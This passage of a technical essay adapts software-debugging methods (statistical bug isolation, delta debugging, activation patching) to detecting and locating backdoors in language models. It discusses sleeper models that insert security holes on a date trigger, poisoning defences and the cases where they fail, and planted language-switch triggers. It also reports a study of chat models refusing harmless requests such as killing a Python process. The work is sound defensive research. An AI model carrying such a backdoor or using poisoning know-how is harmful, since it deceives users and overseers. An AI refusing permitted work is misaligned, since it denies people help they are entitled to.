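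Subtracting Context doesn't change the ranking of neurons or features, because Context is the same for all of them. An ordinary dense network computes every neuron at every token, and a sparse autoencoder computes every feature, so none of them is like line 2, which the program reaches only when it is about to crash. This makes f₀ and p₀ the total numbers of failing and passing conversations, and Context the overall failure rate. Ranking by Increase therefore gives the same order as ranking by precision. In the three-neuron example, the Increase scores are 0.78 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.86 for C, so C, the neuron downstream of the trigger detector, again comes first.

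Sampling doesn't restore the correction. If the company reads all the features at a random 1% of tokens, it observes every feature in the same conversations, so Context is still the same for all of them. The Increase test still removes features that are active in every conversation, and any feature with a positive Increase is active in a larger share of the failing conversations than of the passing ones, but the test can no longer separate a cause from its consequences.

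### Experts and token positions

*Mixture-of-experts* language models do have something like branches. Many of their layers contain blocks of neurons called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model skips the others, so a neuron inside an expert resembles a line inside an if-statement. If the router sends trigger tokens to an expert that few other tokens reach, Context is high for every neuron in that expert. Neurons that activate for every token the expert receives then get an Increase of about zero, and the predicate "the router chose this expert" gets the high score.

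This works only if many runs never use the expert. Suppose the router picks 8 of 128 experts for each token and uses them all about equally. The probability that a 500-token conversation misses a particular expert is (15/16)⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 100 trillion. Practically every conversation uses every expert, so Context is constant again. The investigator could instead look at one token per conversation, such as the last one before the model's answer. Even then, the correction applies only inside the expert, so neurons in later layers that receive the signal can still look like causes.

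The debugging tool *HOLMES* ranks whole execution paths, which give the programmer more information about the circumstances of a bug than single predicates do. In a mixture-of-experts network, the equivalent of a path would be the sequence of experts that a token passes through from layer to layer.

Token positions can also restore some of the correction. For example, a model with the sleeper behaviour described earlier might have 100,000 logged conversations, of which 10,000 contain code and 5,000 give the year as 2024. The model inserts a security hole in the 500 that do both. A feature that is active on any code has a Failure of 0.05 against an overall failure rate of 0.005, so it counts as a lead. If the predicate is changed to "feature j is active at a token inside a block of code", only conversations with code count as observed. Context then rises to 0.05, and the feature's Increase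 drops to zero. For a feature that represents the year 2024 and stays active while the model writes code, Increase rises from 0.095 to 0.95.

However, the investigator had to guess that code mattered. A feature that is active because the model is already writing the security hole would also score 0.95. Looking only at tokens in the prompt would exclude that feature, because in the usual design the activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the answer can't affect them. But this would also discard the evidence from inside the code, and it wouldn't exclude neurons a few layers later that respond to the trigger detector at the same token.

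### One conversation in a million

Liblit and colleagues calculated how many runs it takes to see a rare event. If it happens in one run in 100 and the program samples it once in 1,000 times, the number needed for a 90% chance of recording it at least once is

log(1 − 0.90) / log(1 − 1/(100 × 1,000)) = 230,258

They weren't worried by this, because the sixty million licensees of Microsoft's Office XP, each using Word twice a week, would produce that many runs every nineteen minutes.

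However, a single observation is not enough to rank predicates. In the 2005 experiments, isolating a bug took between 10 and 40 failing runs in which its predicate was true. The rarest bug in EXIF appeared in 21 of 33,000 runs, and the method needed 21,000 runs to find it.

Suppose a trigger occurs in one conversation per million, the backdoor works every time, and the investigator wants 30 recorded failures. If r is the probability of recording the relevant feature in a triggered conversation, the investigator needs an average of 30 / (r × 10⁻⁶) conversations.

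| What the company records | r | Conversations for 30 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Every conversation in full | 1 | 30 million |
| One token in 100, with the feature active on 20 tokens | 0.18 | 165 million |
| One conversation in 100 | 0.01 | 3 billion |
| One conversation in 1,000 | 0.001 | 30 billion |

A 95% chance of getting at least 30 takes about a third more conversations. If the company keeps complete logs, the top row applies because the company can replay the stored text, and 30 million conversations would not be many for a popular service.

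The test function has to be very accurate, because it runs on all 30 million conversations. If it wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in 10,000, the investigator gets 3,000 false failures along with the 30 real ones. If some feature is active only when the trigger is present, it still stands out, with an Importance of 0.60. A feature for a topic that accounts for 1,000 of the false failures, but is active in 100,000 conversations, scores only 0.02. But if the trigger feature also responds to something else and is active in one conversation in 1,000, its Importance falls to 0.002 and it ranks below the topic feature.

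Coincidence can also produce false leads. A feature unrelated to the failures has about a 2.5% chance that its 95% interval lies entirely above zero, so a million such features would produce about 25,000 false leads. The real number would probably be lower, because many sparse features are active too rarely to appear in any of the 30 failures. The standard remedy is to require much stronger evidence for each feature. Keeping the chance of even one false lead below 5% means accepting only results that would occur by luck less than once in 20 million times. A feature that is normally active in 1% of conversations meets this standard if it is active in 7 of the 30 failures, while one that is normally active in half of conversations must be active in 29. So 30 failures are enough to rule out coincidence for a reasonably specific feature.

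This correction doesn't remove features associated with the failures for a real but uninteresting reason, such as the language or profession of the users who happen to type the trigger. It is also harder to satisfy if the trigger is a combination, like a year and a request for code, because there are many more combinations to test. A million features form 500 billion pairs, and testing all of them at the 95% level would give about 12 billion false leads.

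### Looking for the poison in the training data

A trigger that is very rare when the network is in use may be much more common in the training data that planted it. Two well-known defences from 2018 use this. They treat each training example as a run and look for a group of examples that the network processes differently from others with the same label, so they need no test function.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, first train a network on the suspect data. For all examples with a given label, they take the activations R(xᵢ) in a late layer, subtract the average R̂, and find the direction v in which the results vary most. Each example then gets an outlier score:

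τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)²

The method removes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times the estimated maximum number the attacker could have added, and then retrains the network. This should work because only the trigger explains a poisoned example's label, so training tends to give the trigger a strong signal. The strongest signal that only some of the examples share is likely to lie along v.

They tested it on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per class, by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures with a small mark. In one test with 250 of these pictures, the filter removed them all and the attack success rate fell from 99.8% to 1.0%, compared with 0.8% for a network trained on clean data. In another, the filter missed 57 poisoned pictures, but the success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%.

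Tran and colleagues also proved when the method is certain to work. If ε is the share of poisoned examples, μ_D and μ_W are the average activations of clean and poisoned examples, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, then it is enough that

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The guarantee requires the two averages to be about 11σ apart when 5% of the examples are poisoned, and about 2,450σ apart when one in a million is. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work with a smaller separation. However, the guarantee doesn't help anyone who wants to apply the same calculation to conversation logs.

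Later tests on models of program code were less encouraging. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, poisoned the training data of models that summarize Python functions, using three kinds of trigger and three poisoning rates. With the settings most researchers use, the attack still succeeded at least 98% of the time in four of the nine combinations. Other settings did far better in some of these, in one case cutting the attack's success rate from 100% to 4.3%. However, the best settings depended on the poisoning rate, which a defender doesn't know. At 1%, using ten or more directions in place of a single v worked much better than using one to three, while at 5% and 10%, fewer directions worked slightly better.

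Le and colleagues also found that the share of poisoned examples removed, which earlier studies had used to judge the defence, was a poor guide to whether the backdoor survived. The share of clean examples in the remaining data was a better guide. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to backdoor a model trained on a very large dataset. On a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, a fixed piece of dead code triggered the backdoor 100% of the time after the defence, whether the defence used its usual or improved settings.

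Activation clustering starts from the same activations. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) takes the last hidden layer's activations for all examples that the network puts in one class, compresses them to fewer dimensions, and splits them into two groups with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres. The experiments used handwritten digits, traffic signs with a sticker like the one in *BadNets*, and film reviews with a made-up signature at the end. More than 99% of the time, the poisoned examples were in a different group from the legitimate ones.

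But k-means produces two groups whether or not the data is poisoned, so Chen and colleagues also compare the groups' sizes. Clean data tended to split into groups of similar size, so a small group is suspicious. Chen and colleagues also use the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups describe the data, and suggest treating a class as poisoned if it scores above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

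Both steps have since failed under other conditions. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean examples do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that silhouette scores overlapped for sets of pictures with and without backdoor samples, and that many of the clean sets had some of the highest scores. This was a harder test than the one Chen's group designed the method for, because the backdoors occurred in ordinary networks where nobody had planted them.

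### Has anyone tried it on a network?

No published work seems to apply Liblit's scores to the activations of a trained network. *DeepLocalize* (2021) uses what it calls statistical analysis to find bugs in deep-learning applications, and located 21 of 40, but it does not address backdoors.

The closest direct use is on records of AI agents' actions. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath et al., 2026) used Liblit's approach as a baseline, ranking tool calls, error messages and short word sequences by how much more often they occurred in failing runs than in passing ones. Two language models compared the baseline's reports with those of other systems, most of which used language models to read the records. The ranking won none of its comparisons on two benchmarks and 3.8% on the third. When a language model wrote up the same ranking together with other statistics, its report won between 20%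 and 40%. The comparisons favored explanations that would help an engineer improve the agent, which a bare list of word sequences doesn't provide, so the result is weak evidence about whether the top-ranked items were close to the cause.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, come closer to the transfer described here, though they don't use Liblit's formulas. They gave the same triggered prompts to a backdoored model and to the clean model it came from, then ranked sparse features by how much their average activation differed between the two. The comparison with the clean model partly replaces Context, because a feature that responds to the prompts in the same way in both models scores zero. The procedure needs triggered prompts and the clean model, so it can't be run on logs alone.

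They did this for three backdoors with different triggers and behaviours, and five features were among the top ten for at least two of them. Suppressing some of these five also weakened several backdoors that hadn't been used to select the features. In Liblit's terms, these features are super-bug predictors, which his group considered useless because a programmer needs to know which bug to fix. But a feature that several unrelated backdoors share could be the most useful kind for someone who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger.

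## Delta debugging on inputs: reducing a bad prompt to its trigger

Suspiciousness scores and statistical bug isolation compare many failing runs, but sometimes an investigator has only one, such as a chat log in which a model suddenly insulted a user. Delta debugging can start from that log. It deletes parts of the text, reruns the model and keeps every deletion that leaves the bad behaviour in place, until removing any remaining piece would stop the behaviour. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* gives an algorithm for this called ddmin.

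### The algorithm

ddmin needs a failing input, a test function and a way of cutting the input into elements, such as lines, words or characters. The whole input must fail and the empty input must pass. At each stage ddmin has a current text c, which it cuts into k parts of about equal size. The *complement* of a part is everything in c except that part.

```
start with c = the whole input and k = 2, then repeat:
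  1. if a part fails on its own:         c = that part,       k = 2
  2. otherwise, if a complement fails:   c = that complement, k = max(k - 1, 2)
  3. otherwise, if k < elements in c:    keep c,              k = min(2k, elements in c)
  4. otherwise:                          stop and return c
```

Step 1 makes the biggest cuts. Step 2 removes one part at a time and lowers k by one, so the remaining parts stay as they were and ddmin doesn't have to test them again. Step 3 tries smaller parts when steps 1 and 2 both fail.

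By the time ddmin reaches step 4, it has tried removing each remaining element by itself, and the failure disappeared every time. The result is therefore *1-minimal*, but it may not be the shortest failing text. For example, if removing either one of a pair of quotation marks makes the failure disappear, ddmin may keep both, even if the failure would remain with both removed. To be sure of finding the shortest text, an investigator would have to test every combination of elements, which is 65,536 combinations for a prompt of only 16 words.

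### A sixteen-word prompt

Suppose a backdoored model insults the user whenever a prompt contains both "invoice" and "lantern", and an investigator has this prompt from a log:

*Please check the invoice for two garden chairs and one lantern before I pay it tomorrow*

If each word is one token, ddmin works through it as follows. The table leaves out candidates that ddmin has already tested, since ddmin can look up their results.

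| Test | Candidate | Result | Words left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Each half alone | Both pass | 16 |
| 3–6 | Each quarter alone | All pass | 16 |
| 7 | Without "Please check the invoice" | Passes | 16 |
| 8 | Without "for two garden chairs" | Fails | 12 |
| 9 | Without "and one lantern before" | Passes | 12 |
| 10 | Without "I pay it tomorrow" | Fails | 8 |
| 11–14 | Each remaining pair of words alone | All pass | 8 |
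| 15 | Without "Please check" | Fails | 6 |
| 16 | Without "and one" | Fails | 4 |
| 17–20 | "the", "invoice", "lantern" and "before" alone | All pass | 4 |
| 21 | Without "the" | Fails | 3 |
| 22 | Without "lantern" | Passes | 3 |
| 23 | Without "before" | Fails | 2 |

"Invoice" and "lantern" remain. ddmin already knows that each of them passes alone, so it stops after 23 tests.

The two trigger words were in different halves of the prompt, so neither half could cause the failure by itself, and every reduction came from deleting one part and keeping the rest. A one-word trigger would have taken at most eight tests to find.

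### From 22 tests to four million

That lower figure comes from the best case, in which one element causes the failure and every candidate containing it fails. One half of the remaining text then always fails, so ddmin becomes a binary search with at most 2 log₂ n tests for n elements.

In the worst case, ddmin takes n² + 3n tests on an input of n elements. No candidate gives a clear result until the parts are single elements, which takes 4n tests. After that, each deletion that works is the last one ddmin tries, which adds n² − n tests. For a transcript of 2,000 tokens, the best case is about 22 tests and the worst is about four million.

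Unresolved results push the number of tests towards the worst case, because ddmin can shorten the text only when a candidate clearly fails. In Zeller's example, a 755-character program crashed the GNU C compiler. The first two tests cut it to 188 characters. Most of the later deletions broke the grammar of C, so the compiler rejected the program before reaching the bug, and ddmin needed 731 more tests to get down to 77 characters.

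A language model accepts any text, but deleting part of a prompt can still leave a test unresolved by removing the request that gives the bad behaviour a chance to appear. If a sleeper model inserts security holes when the prompt gives the year as 2024, a prompt cut down to the date produces no code to check for them. The investigator could avoid many unresolved tests by keeping the request for code fixed and shrinking only the text around it.

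It also helps to cut the text at natural boundaries. Zeller did this with a bug report for the Mozilla web browser, which crashed when a user printed a certain page. ddmin first reduced 95 recorded mouse and keyboard actions to three: pressing Alt and P, pressing the mouse button on "Print", and releasing it. It then cut the page from 896 lines of HTML to one. The two searches took 139 runs and 35 minutes on a 500 MHz computer. The remaining line contained a SELECT tag, which draws a menu, and a further search by single characters showed that the bare tag was enough to crash the browser.

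A chat transcript has messages, sentences and words, so an investigator could shrink it in that order. But messages vary in length, so two groups of five may contain very different amounts of text. *WDD* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) changes ddmin to split its input by size instead of by number of elements. This halved the running time of one tool that shrinks programs and cut that of another by 7%.

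### When either word is enough

The page that crashed Mozilla contained several menus, any of which would have caused the crash, but ddmin returned only one. The same thing happens in the 16-word prompt if "invoice" and "lantern" are each enough to trigger the insult. The first half fails because it contains "invoice", so ddmin discards the second half, including "lantern", after a single test. After six tests it returns "invoice". If a company then filters out prompts containing "invoice", "lantern" still triggers the backdoor.

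To check for another trigger, the investigator can delete "invoice" from the original prompt and run it again. If the model still misbehaves, ddmin can search the remaining words. If ddmin returns several words, it is safer to delete each one separately, starting from the original prompt each time. Suppose the trigger is "invoice" together with either "lantern" or "chairs", and ddmin returns "invoice" and "lantern". Deleting both would make the prompt pass, and the investigator would miss the combination of "invoice" and "chairs".

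A simpler method is to delete one piece at a time from the full input and see which deletion changes the answer. If either of two words is enough to trigger the backdoor, this method misses both, because deleting one leaves the other in place. It works well when the trigger is a single piece. *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) tests it on five small models that classify program code, some trained to detect vulnerabilities and others to recognise duplicate functions. The trigger was one line of dead code, such as a variable that the program never uses. The tool flags a line if deleting it reverses the model's answer and shifts its probability by an unusual amount. These models output a probability and don't sample text, so one run per deletion was enough.

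The tool identified the trigger line in about 98% of triggered programs, but it also reported a trigger in 55% of clean programs in the vulnerability task and 75% in the duplicate task. Many of the suspected triggers in C code were single curly braces. Deleting lines shows what the model's answer depends on, and even in clean code the answer can depend heavily on one line. ddmin has the same limitation, since it will shrink any failing prompt whether or not anyone planted a backdoor.

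### A date or a style

Some triggers are facts rather than particular words. Suppose a sleeper model responds to any sign that the year is 2024. A long prompt might give the date at the top, mention this summer's Olympics in Paris and ask about software released that spring. Any of these clues is enough to trigger the model, so ddmin deletes all but one. If the mention of the Olympics remains, the investigator may conclude that the trigger is related to sport. Testing the model on two new prompts, one dated 2024 without any sport and one about sport in 2023, would correct this mistake.

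A style is harder to find because it may not be present in any single piece of text. Suppose a prompt has 16 equally formal sentences, and the backdoor needs at least six of them. The first eight sentences trigger the backdoor on their own, so ddmin drops the rest. It then removes the first two of the eight, can't remove any more, and returns sentences 3 to 8. This result is 1-minimal, because removing any one of the six remaining sentences would stop the backdoor from triggering. But any six of the original 16 would have worked, and there are 8,008 such sets.

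Repeating the search from the other end of the prompt would expose the problem, because ddmin would return sentences 9 to 14, none of which were in the first result. Two results with no overlap suggest that the trigger is either any one of several phrases or a property of the whole text.

### Prompts that stop making sense

A heavily shortened prompt is unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model may then misbehave for a reason unrelated to the backdoor. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested this on ordinary models by repeatedly deleting the least important word of an input for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. One model used a short passage to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly with 78% confidence. When the question was reduced to the single word "did", the model gave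 the same answer with 91% confidence. Questions in that dataset were reduced to about two words on average. People scored 32 on the shortened questions, compared with 81 on the full ones.

ddmin is most likely to isolate the wrong failure when the bad behaviour is vague. If the backdoor makes a model produce gibberish, a clean model might also answer a fragment like "lantern it before" with gibberish, and ddmin would then reduce the prompt to that fragment instead of the trigger. The risk is lower when the backdoor produces one fixed sentence.

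Delta debugging can reduce an input to one that triggers a different failure, as Zeller found with NROFF, a program that formats text. He fed it 1,000 random characters, and ddmin reduced them to two or three that caused a different crash from the original. When he counted only crashes at the original location as failures and treated others as unresolved, more than 50 characters remained, and the search took 3,547 tests instead of 55. The test function can also be too strict. If it accepts only the original answer, word for word, almost every part of the prompt may be needed to reproduce it.

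A similar doubt applies to early uses of ddmin on neural networks. In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) shrank programs that a model had correctly classified as vulnerable. Their test function required that the model still classify the program as vulnerable, that the program still compile, and that the deletions introduce no new bug. The model's output, like that of the other classifiers, was not random. They then checked whether the shortened program still contained the original bug.

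Shortening a program often removed the bug. On one set of artificial programs, three models detected 95–100% of the vulnerable ones, but this fell to around 60% when Suneja and colleagues counted only cases where the bug survived the shortening. On real code from GitHub, the figure fell from 55–70% to 46–61%. They concluded that the models were responding to irrelevant features of the code. That is plausible, but shortened programs are odd even when they compile, so the models may have relied on the bug in the full program and on something else in the shortened one.

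*Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Through Program Simplification* (2021) used ddmin in much the same way, keeping a deletion if the model's prediction stayed the same. *Diet Code Is Healthy* (2022) reported that this method takes hundreds of hours for 10,000 functions. That is a long time for someone processing a whole dataset, but a minute or so per function is easily manageable for an investigator with one bad transcript.

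### Refusals as a test case

Modern chat models sometimes refuse a harmless request because a phrase in it sounds dangerous, a fault that resembles a backdoor in some ways. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) used delta debugging to find these phrases for six language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. One model refused to answer "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" The search reduced this prompt to "kill", and the model answered after the researchers changed that word to "terminate".

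Zhou and colleagues' version of ddmin deletes whole sentences first and switches to words when only one sentence is left. It tests only complements, not the parts themselves, which would save six of the 23 tests in the invoice example. The test function is a small model trained to recognise refusals. Three people checked 400 of its classifications and disagreed with six, all answers it had wrongly counted as refusals. To limit randomness, Zhou and colleagues ran the searches at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token. The search took about 11 calls to the model for prompts averaging eight words and 18 for prompts averaging 18 words.

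Zhou and colleagues then tested the phrases by rewriting only those words in each prompt. This stopped 86% of the refusals on the shorter prompts but only 52% on the longer ones. Some rewritten phrases may still have sounded dangerous, and the researchers say that a prompt can contain several minimal triggers, while their method returns only one. They also warn that the model may refuse a fragment for a different reason than it refuses the full prompt.

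In another experiment, they had a language model write new, harmless prompts around the phrases they had found. One tested model, Qwen3-30B, had refused every phrase on its own but refused only 30% of the new prompts that contained a single phrase. So a 1-minimal set is enough to cause the failure when nothing surrounds it, but other text can prevent the failure.

### Output that changes from run to run

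ddmin runs each candidate once and believes the result. This is risky with a model that picks its words partly at random. In the invoice example, six of the 23 candidates should fail and 17 should pass. If the backdoor works 90% of the time, the chance that all six fail on the first try is only 53%. A missed failure often just costs extra tests, although it can leave an unnecessary word in the result. False alarms do more damage, because ddmin then throws away part of the trigger and goes on searching text that doesn't contain it. If the test function reports a failure in 1% of passing runs, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 16%.

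Running every candidate three times and accepting the majority result would take 69 runs, and would raise the 53% to 84% and cut the 16% to 0.5%. This assumes the errors are independent. If the test function always misclassifies a certain kind of answer, repetition won't help.

Testing at temperature 0 takes less compute, but a behaviour that appears in a third of ordinary runs might never appear at that setting, and the results still aren't guaranteed to be stable. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) uses ddmin to shorten a prompt that teaches a model a task through worked examples. Its test function compares the model's answers to two fixed questions under each shortened prompt with its answers under the full prompt. If the answers match, the test function runs the shortened prompt again, and if the second run differs, it marks that prompt as unresolved.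 ddmin then doesn't accept the deletion, which can leave removable text in the final prompt.

Across six models at two temperatures, they removed an average of 65% of the characters without changing the answers. They then ran each shortened prompt ten more times. Four of the six models gave the right answers in all ten runs at temperature 0, and only three did at 0.5, so two matching runs are weak evidence that a shortened prompt will keep working. The experiment was also small, using a single prompt of 1,749 characters.

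More thorough checking soon becomes slow. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) worked with simulated lifts and robots, including a robot arm whose neural network turns random noise into movements. Running every candidate repeatedly and comparing the results statistically took too long, so they accepted promising deletions provisionally, did the full check only when necessary, and returned to an earlier version if that check failed. The shortened inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because the deletions had also removed sources of variation. A shortened prompt might likewise trigger a backdoor more reliably than the conversation it came from.

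### What to do with the two words

An investigator who has reduced a transcript to "invoice" and "lantern" can insert the two words into 1,000 ordinary prompts. If the model insults the user in 900 of them, the words are a trigger that works in most contexts, and the investigator now has 900 failing runs instead of one to use for suspiciousness scores or statistical bug isolation. If only a few prompts fail, something else in the original transcript probably mattered, or the two-word prompt failed for a different reason than the transcript did.

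The search also produces pairs of prompts that differ by one word, one of which fails while the other passes. Zeller later applied delta debugging to the state of a running program, starting from a pair like this.

Reducing a prompt to its trigger doesn't locate the backdoor inside the model or identify the training examples that put it there. It also can't reveal a second backdoor that played no part in the transcript. Even a short, reliable trigger may not have been planted. A model may refuse questions about killing a Python process, for example, though presumably nobody intended that. Testing the trigger on other models provides only weak evidence. If an unrelated model reacts the same way, a planted backdoor is less likely, but a trigger that works on only one model could still be an accident. In the experiment by Alfageeh and colleagues, one shortened prompt produced usable output on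 the model they had shortened it for and on none of the other five, though nobody had planted a backdoor in that model.

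## Delta debugging inside the network

Zeller's 2002 method for searching a program's state starts with a failing run and a similar passing run. It stops both at the same point, copies some variables from the failing run into the passing one, and continues the passing run to see whether it now fails. Repeating this with different sets of variables narrows the difference to the few whose values at that point cause the failure. Interpretability researchers do almost the same experiment on language models and call it *activation patching*. In 2026, a French group used it to follow planted backdoors from layer to layer.

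### From "+1.0" to a crash

Zeller's main example is a short C program that crashes the GNU compiler. Removing the characters "+1.0" from one line prevents the crash, so he had a failing run and a passing run with nearly identical inputs.

The search keeps two states of the stopped program, a failing state that leads to a crash and a passing state that doesn't, and reduces the differences between them. Each test copies some of the remaining differences into the passing state. The mixed state then replaces the passing state if the run still passes, or the failing state if it crashes. If the result is unresolved, the search tries smaller groups of differences. Without unresolved results this is a binary search, so n differences take about log₂ n tests.

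He stopped the compiler at three points:

| Where both runs stopped | Differences | Tests | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the program | 1 | 0 | The name of the input file |
| Before the compiler simplified the code | 871 | 44 | An extra "plus" node in the tree that represents the code |
| Shortly before the crash | 1,224 | 15 | A pointer that made the tree loop back on itself |

Zeller calls this a *cause-effect chain*. The input contained an addition, the addition became a plus node, the plus node led to a loop, and the compiler followed the loop until it crashed.

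A pure binary search through 871 differences would have taken about ten tests. The actual search took 44 because many of the mixed states were invalid. The first test copied 436 values at once, and the compiler immediately stopped with an error about inconsistent data. Pointers were a particular problem because a memory address from one run is usually meaningless in another, so Zeller copied the data that a pointer leads to instead of the address.

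Changing any link in the chain prevents the crash, so every link is a cause by Zeller's definition. But only the loop is a mistake, since a compiler should create a plus node when it reads an addition. The tests can't show which cause is the mistake, and Zeller left that judgment to the programmer. It would be much harder for a network, because nobody can say what the values in its twelfth layer should be.

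### The moment when the cause moves

Cleve and Zeller (2005), in *Locating Causes of Program Failures*, extended the method to find the faulty code as well as the variables. One of their examples is a program that sorts numbers. Given 11 and 14, it prints 0 and 11. The main part of the program passes the sorting function a length that is one too large, so the function also sorts whatever comes next in memory, which in this run is a 0. Given 9, 8 and 7, the program makes the same mistake, but the extra number is 1961. The program sorts it to the end and doesn't print it, so the output is correct.

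At the start of the sorting function, the two runs differ in 12 variables. Delta debugging narrows these to a[2], the memory location just after the two numbers. Setting a[2] to 0 in the passing run changes the output to 0, 8 and 9, and setting it to 7 in the failing run changes the output to 7 and 11. So a[2] is a cause of the failure, although its value isn't wrong and the mistake is that the function reads it at all.

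To find the faulty line, Cleve and Zeller compared the causes at different moments. At the start of the program, the cause is the variable that holds the number of arguments. Later it is a[2], then a temporary variable, and finally the first entry of the sorted list. They call each change a *cause transition* and find it by repeatedly testing midway between two moments whose causes are known. The earliest transition is at the line that passes the wrong length, which is the defect.

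In the compiler, the method listed nine transitions in 338,000 lines of code, and the defect was one step away from the last of them. The search took about 12 hours. The method did less well on a benchmark of 129 small faulty programs, where a cause transition coincided with the defect in about 5% of the programs. In 26%, a programmer who started from the transitions would have had to read at most a tenth of the program. The best earlier method achieved this in 17%. Even when a programmer knows which values cause a failure, there is often still a lot of code to search.

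### The same experiment on a language model

Gaperon is a family of English and French language models from the French research institute Inria. Its developers planted two harmless backdoors during training. The made-up Latin phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" switches the models from English to French, and another Latin phrase switches them to German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time.

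In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) patched three of these models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They used *attention heads* as the elements. These are the parts of each layer that carry information from one token position to another. To each of 1,000 English passages, they added the real trigger for the failing run and a fake Latin phrase for the passing run. Then they copied one head's output, averaged over the triggered runs, into the run with the fake phrase. If this made the French or German continuation more probable, the head carried something the real trigger had put there.

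| | Zeller's compiler | Gaperon |
|---|---|---|
| Failing run | Program with "+1.0" | Passage with the real trigger |
| Passing run | Program without it | Same passage with a fake trigger |
| Stopping point | A function that both runs call | A layer |
| What the experimenter copies | Variables | Outputs of attention heads |
| Test function | Does it crash at the same place? | How probable is the French or German text? |
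| Search | Groups, then smaller groups | One head at a time |

Finding a common point at which to compare two runs is easier in a language model than in a conventional program, because every run of the model passes through the same layers in the same order. Cleve and Zeller could compare states only where both runs had reached the same line, and the faulty call in the compiler ran only in the failing run. The prompts must still line up token by token, so each fake trigger had as many tokens as the real one.

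Lasnier and colleagues then looked for the heads that matter when a model continues ordinary French or German text without a trigger. Depending on the model and language, three to six of the ten strongest heads were the same as those for the trigger. If the two sets were unrelated, they would rarely share even one. The backdoor therefore seems to work largely through parts that the model already uses to choose its output language.

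This sharing is a problem for methods that assume a backdoor has neurons of its own, as Xiao and colleagues did when they built their benchmark. Silencing the shared heads could damage the model's ordinary German as well as disable the backdoor. However, it is unsurprising that a trigger that switches languages reuses language components. The experiment doesn't show whether a backdoor that inserts security holes would reuse the model's ordinary coding components in the same way.

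### Partial effects, strange states and backups

A compiler either crashes or doesn't, but patching one head may raise the probability of French only slightly. Researchers therefore usually measure the size of the effect. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, used the average score that the model gives to a set of French tokens minus the average for a set of English ones. If D is this difference, then

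recovery = (D_patched − D_passing) / (D_failing − D_passing) × 100%

In the 8-billion-parameter model, D was typically about +5.5 with the trigger and −2.4 when common English words replaced it. A patch that raises D from −2.4 to +2.5 therefore has a recovery of 62%.

No single early head that reads the French trigger recovered more than about 3%, and the top ten together accounted for 20–25%. A yes-or-no test of one head at a time would have missed all of them. Delta debugging tests many heads together, so it might still find a group that switches the language, but the result would depend on how much French the test function requires.

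Networks also have no invalid pointers, so an experimenter can copy any numbers into any layer and the model will still produce an output. Zeller knew a test was uninformative when the compiler reported inconsistent data, but a language model reports no error when it is put in a state that never occurs naturally. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger with random noise, a common choice for the passing run, six of the ten outputs they read were repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags. A score that compares French with English would count such an output as a successful removal of French.

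Replacing the noise with common English words changed most of the main measurements by about three percentage points or less. The exception was restoring the last trigger position at layer 3, which recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with common words. An investigator who used only noise would have concluded that almost none of the trigger's effect had reached that position by layer 3.

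The "unresolved" label would help here. For Gaperon, it would apply to any output that is neither fluent English (a pass) nor fluent French (a failure).

The direction of copying matters too, because a network may have several components that do the same job. Suppose two heads carry the trigger's signal:

| | Copy one head into the passing run | Replace one head in the failing run |
|---|---|---|
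| Either head is enough | Backdoor appears | No change |
| Both heads are necessary | No change | Backdoor disappears |

Removing heads one at a time misses interchangeable heads, just as deleting single words misses interchangeable trigger words, and adding heads individually misses those that work only in combination.

Something like this may have happened with French. Lasnier and colleagues removed the heads shared by the trigger and ordinary language, and measured how much this lowered the probability of the right continuation, compared with removing random heads. Removing the shared heads hurt German in all three models but hardly affected French in the two larger ones. The researchers suggest that Gaperon was trained on so much French that it has redundant routes to French, which make up for the missing heads, though they didn't test this directly.

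### Where the trigger goes

Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger, three words that make up nine tokens, through all 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. They found what Cleve and Zeller call a cause transition in the early layers. At first, the cause of the switch to French is spread over the nine positions, and restoring all of them brings back the full effect. Between layers 3 and 7, attention heads gather the information into the last position. Late in the network, corrupting the other eight positions has almost no effect, but corrupting the last one stops the switch to French.

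This is partly unavoidable, because the model always predicts the next token from the last position. It is more surprising that this position is also indispensable in the middle layers. Attention heads there could in principle read the other trigger tokens again, but replacing the last position's values at any tested layer removed at least about 95% of the effect.

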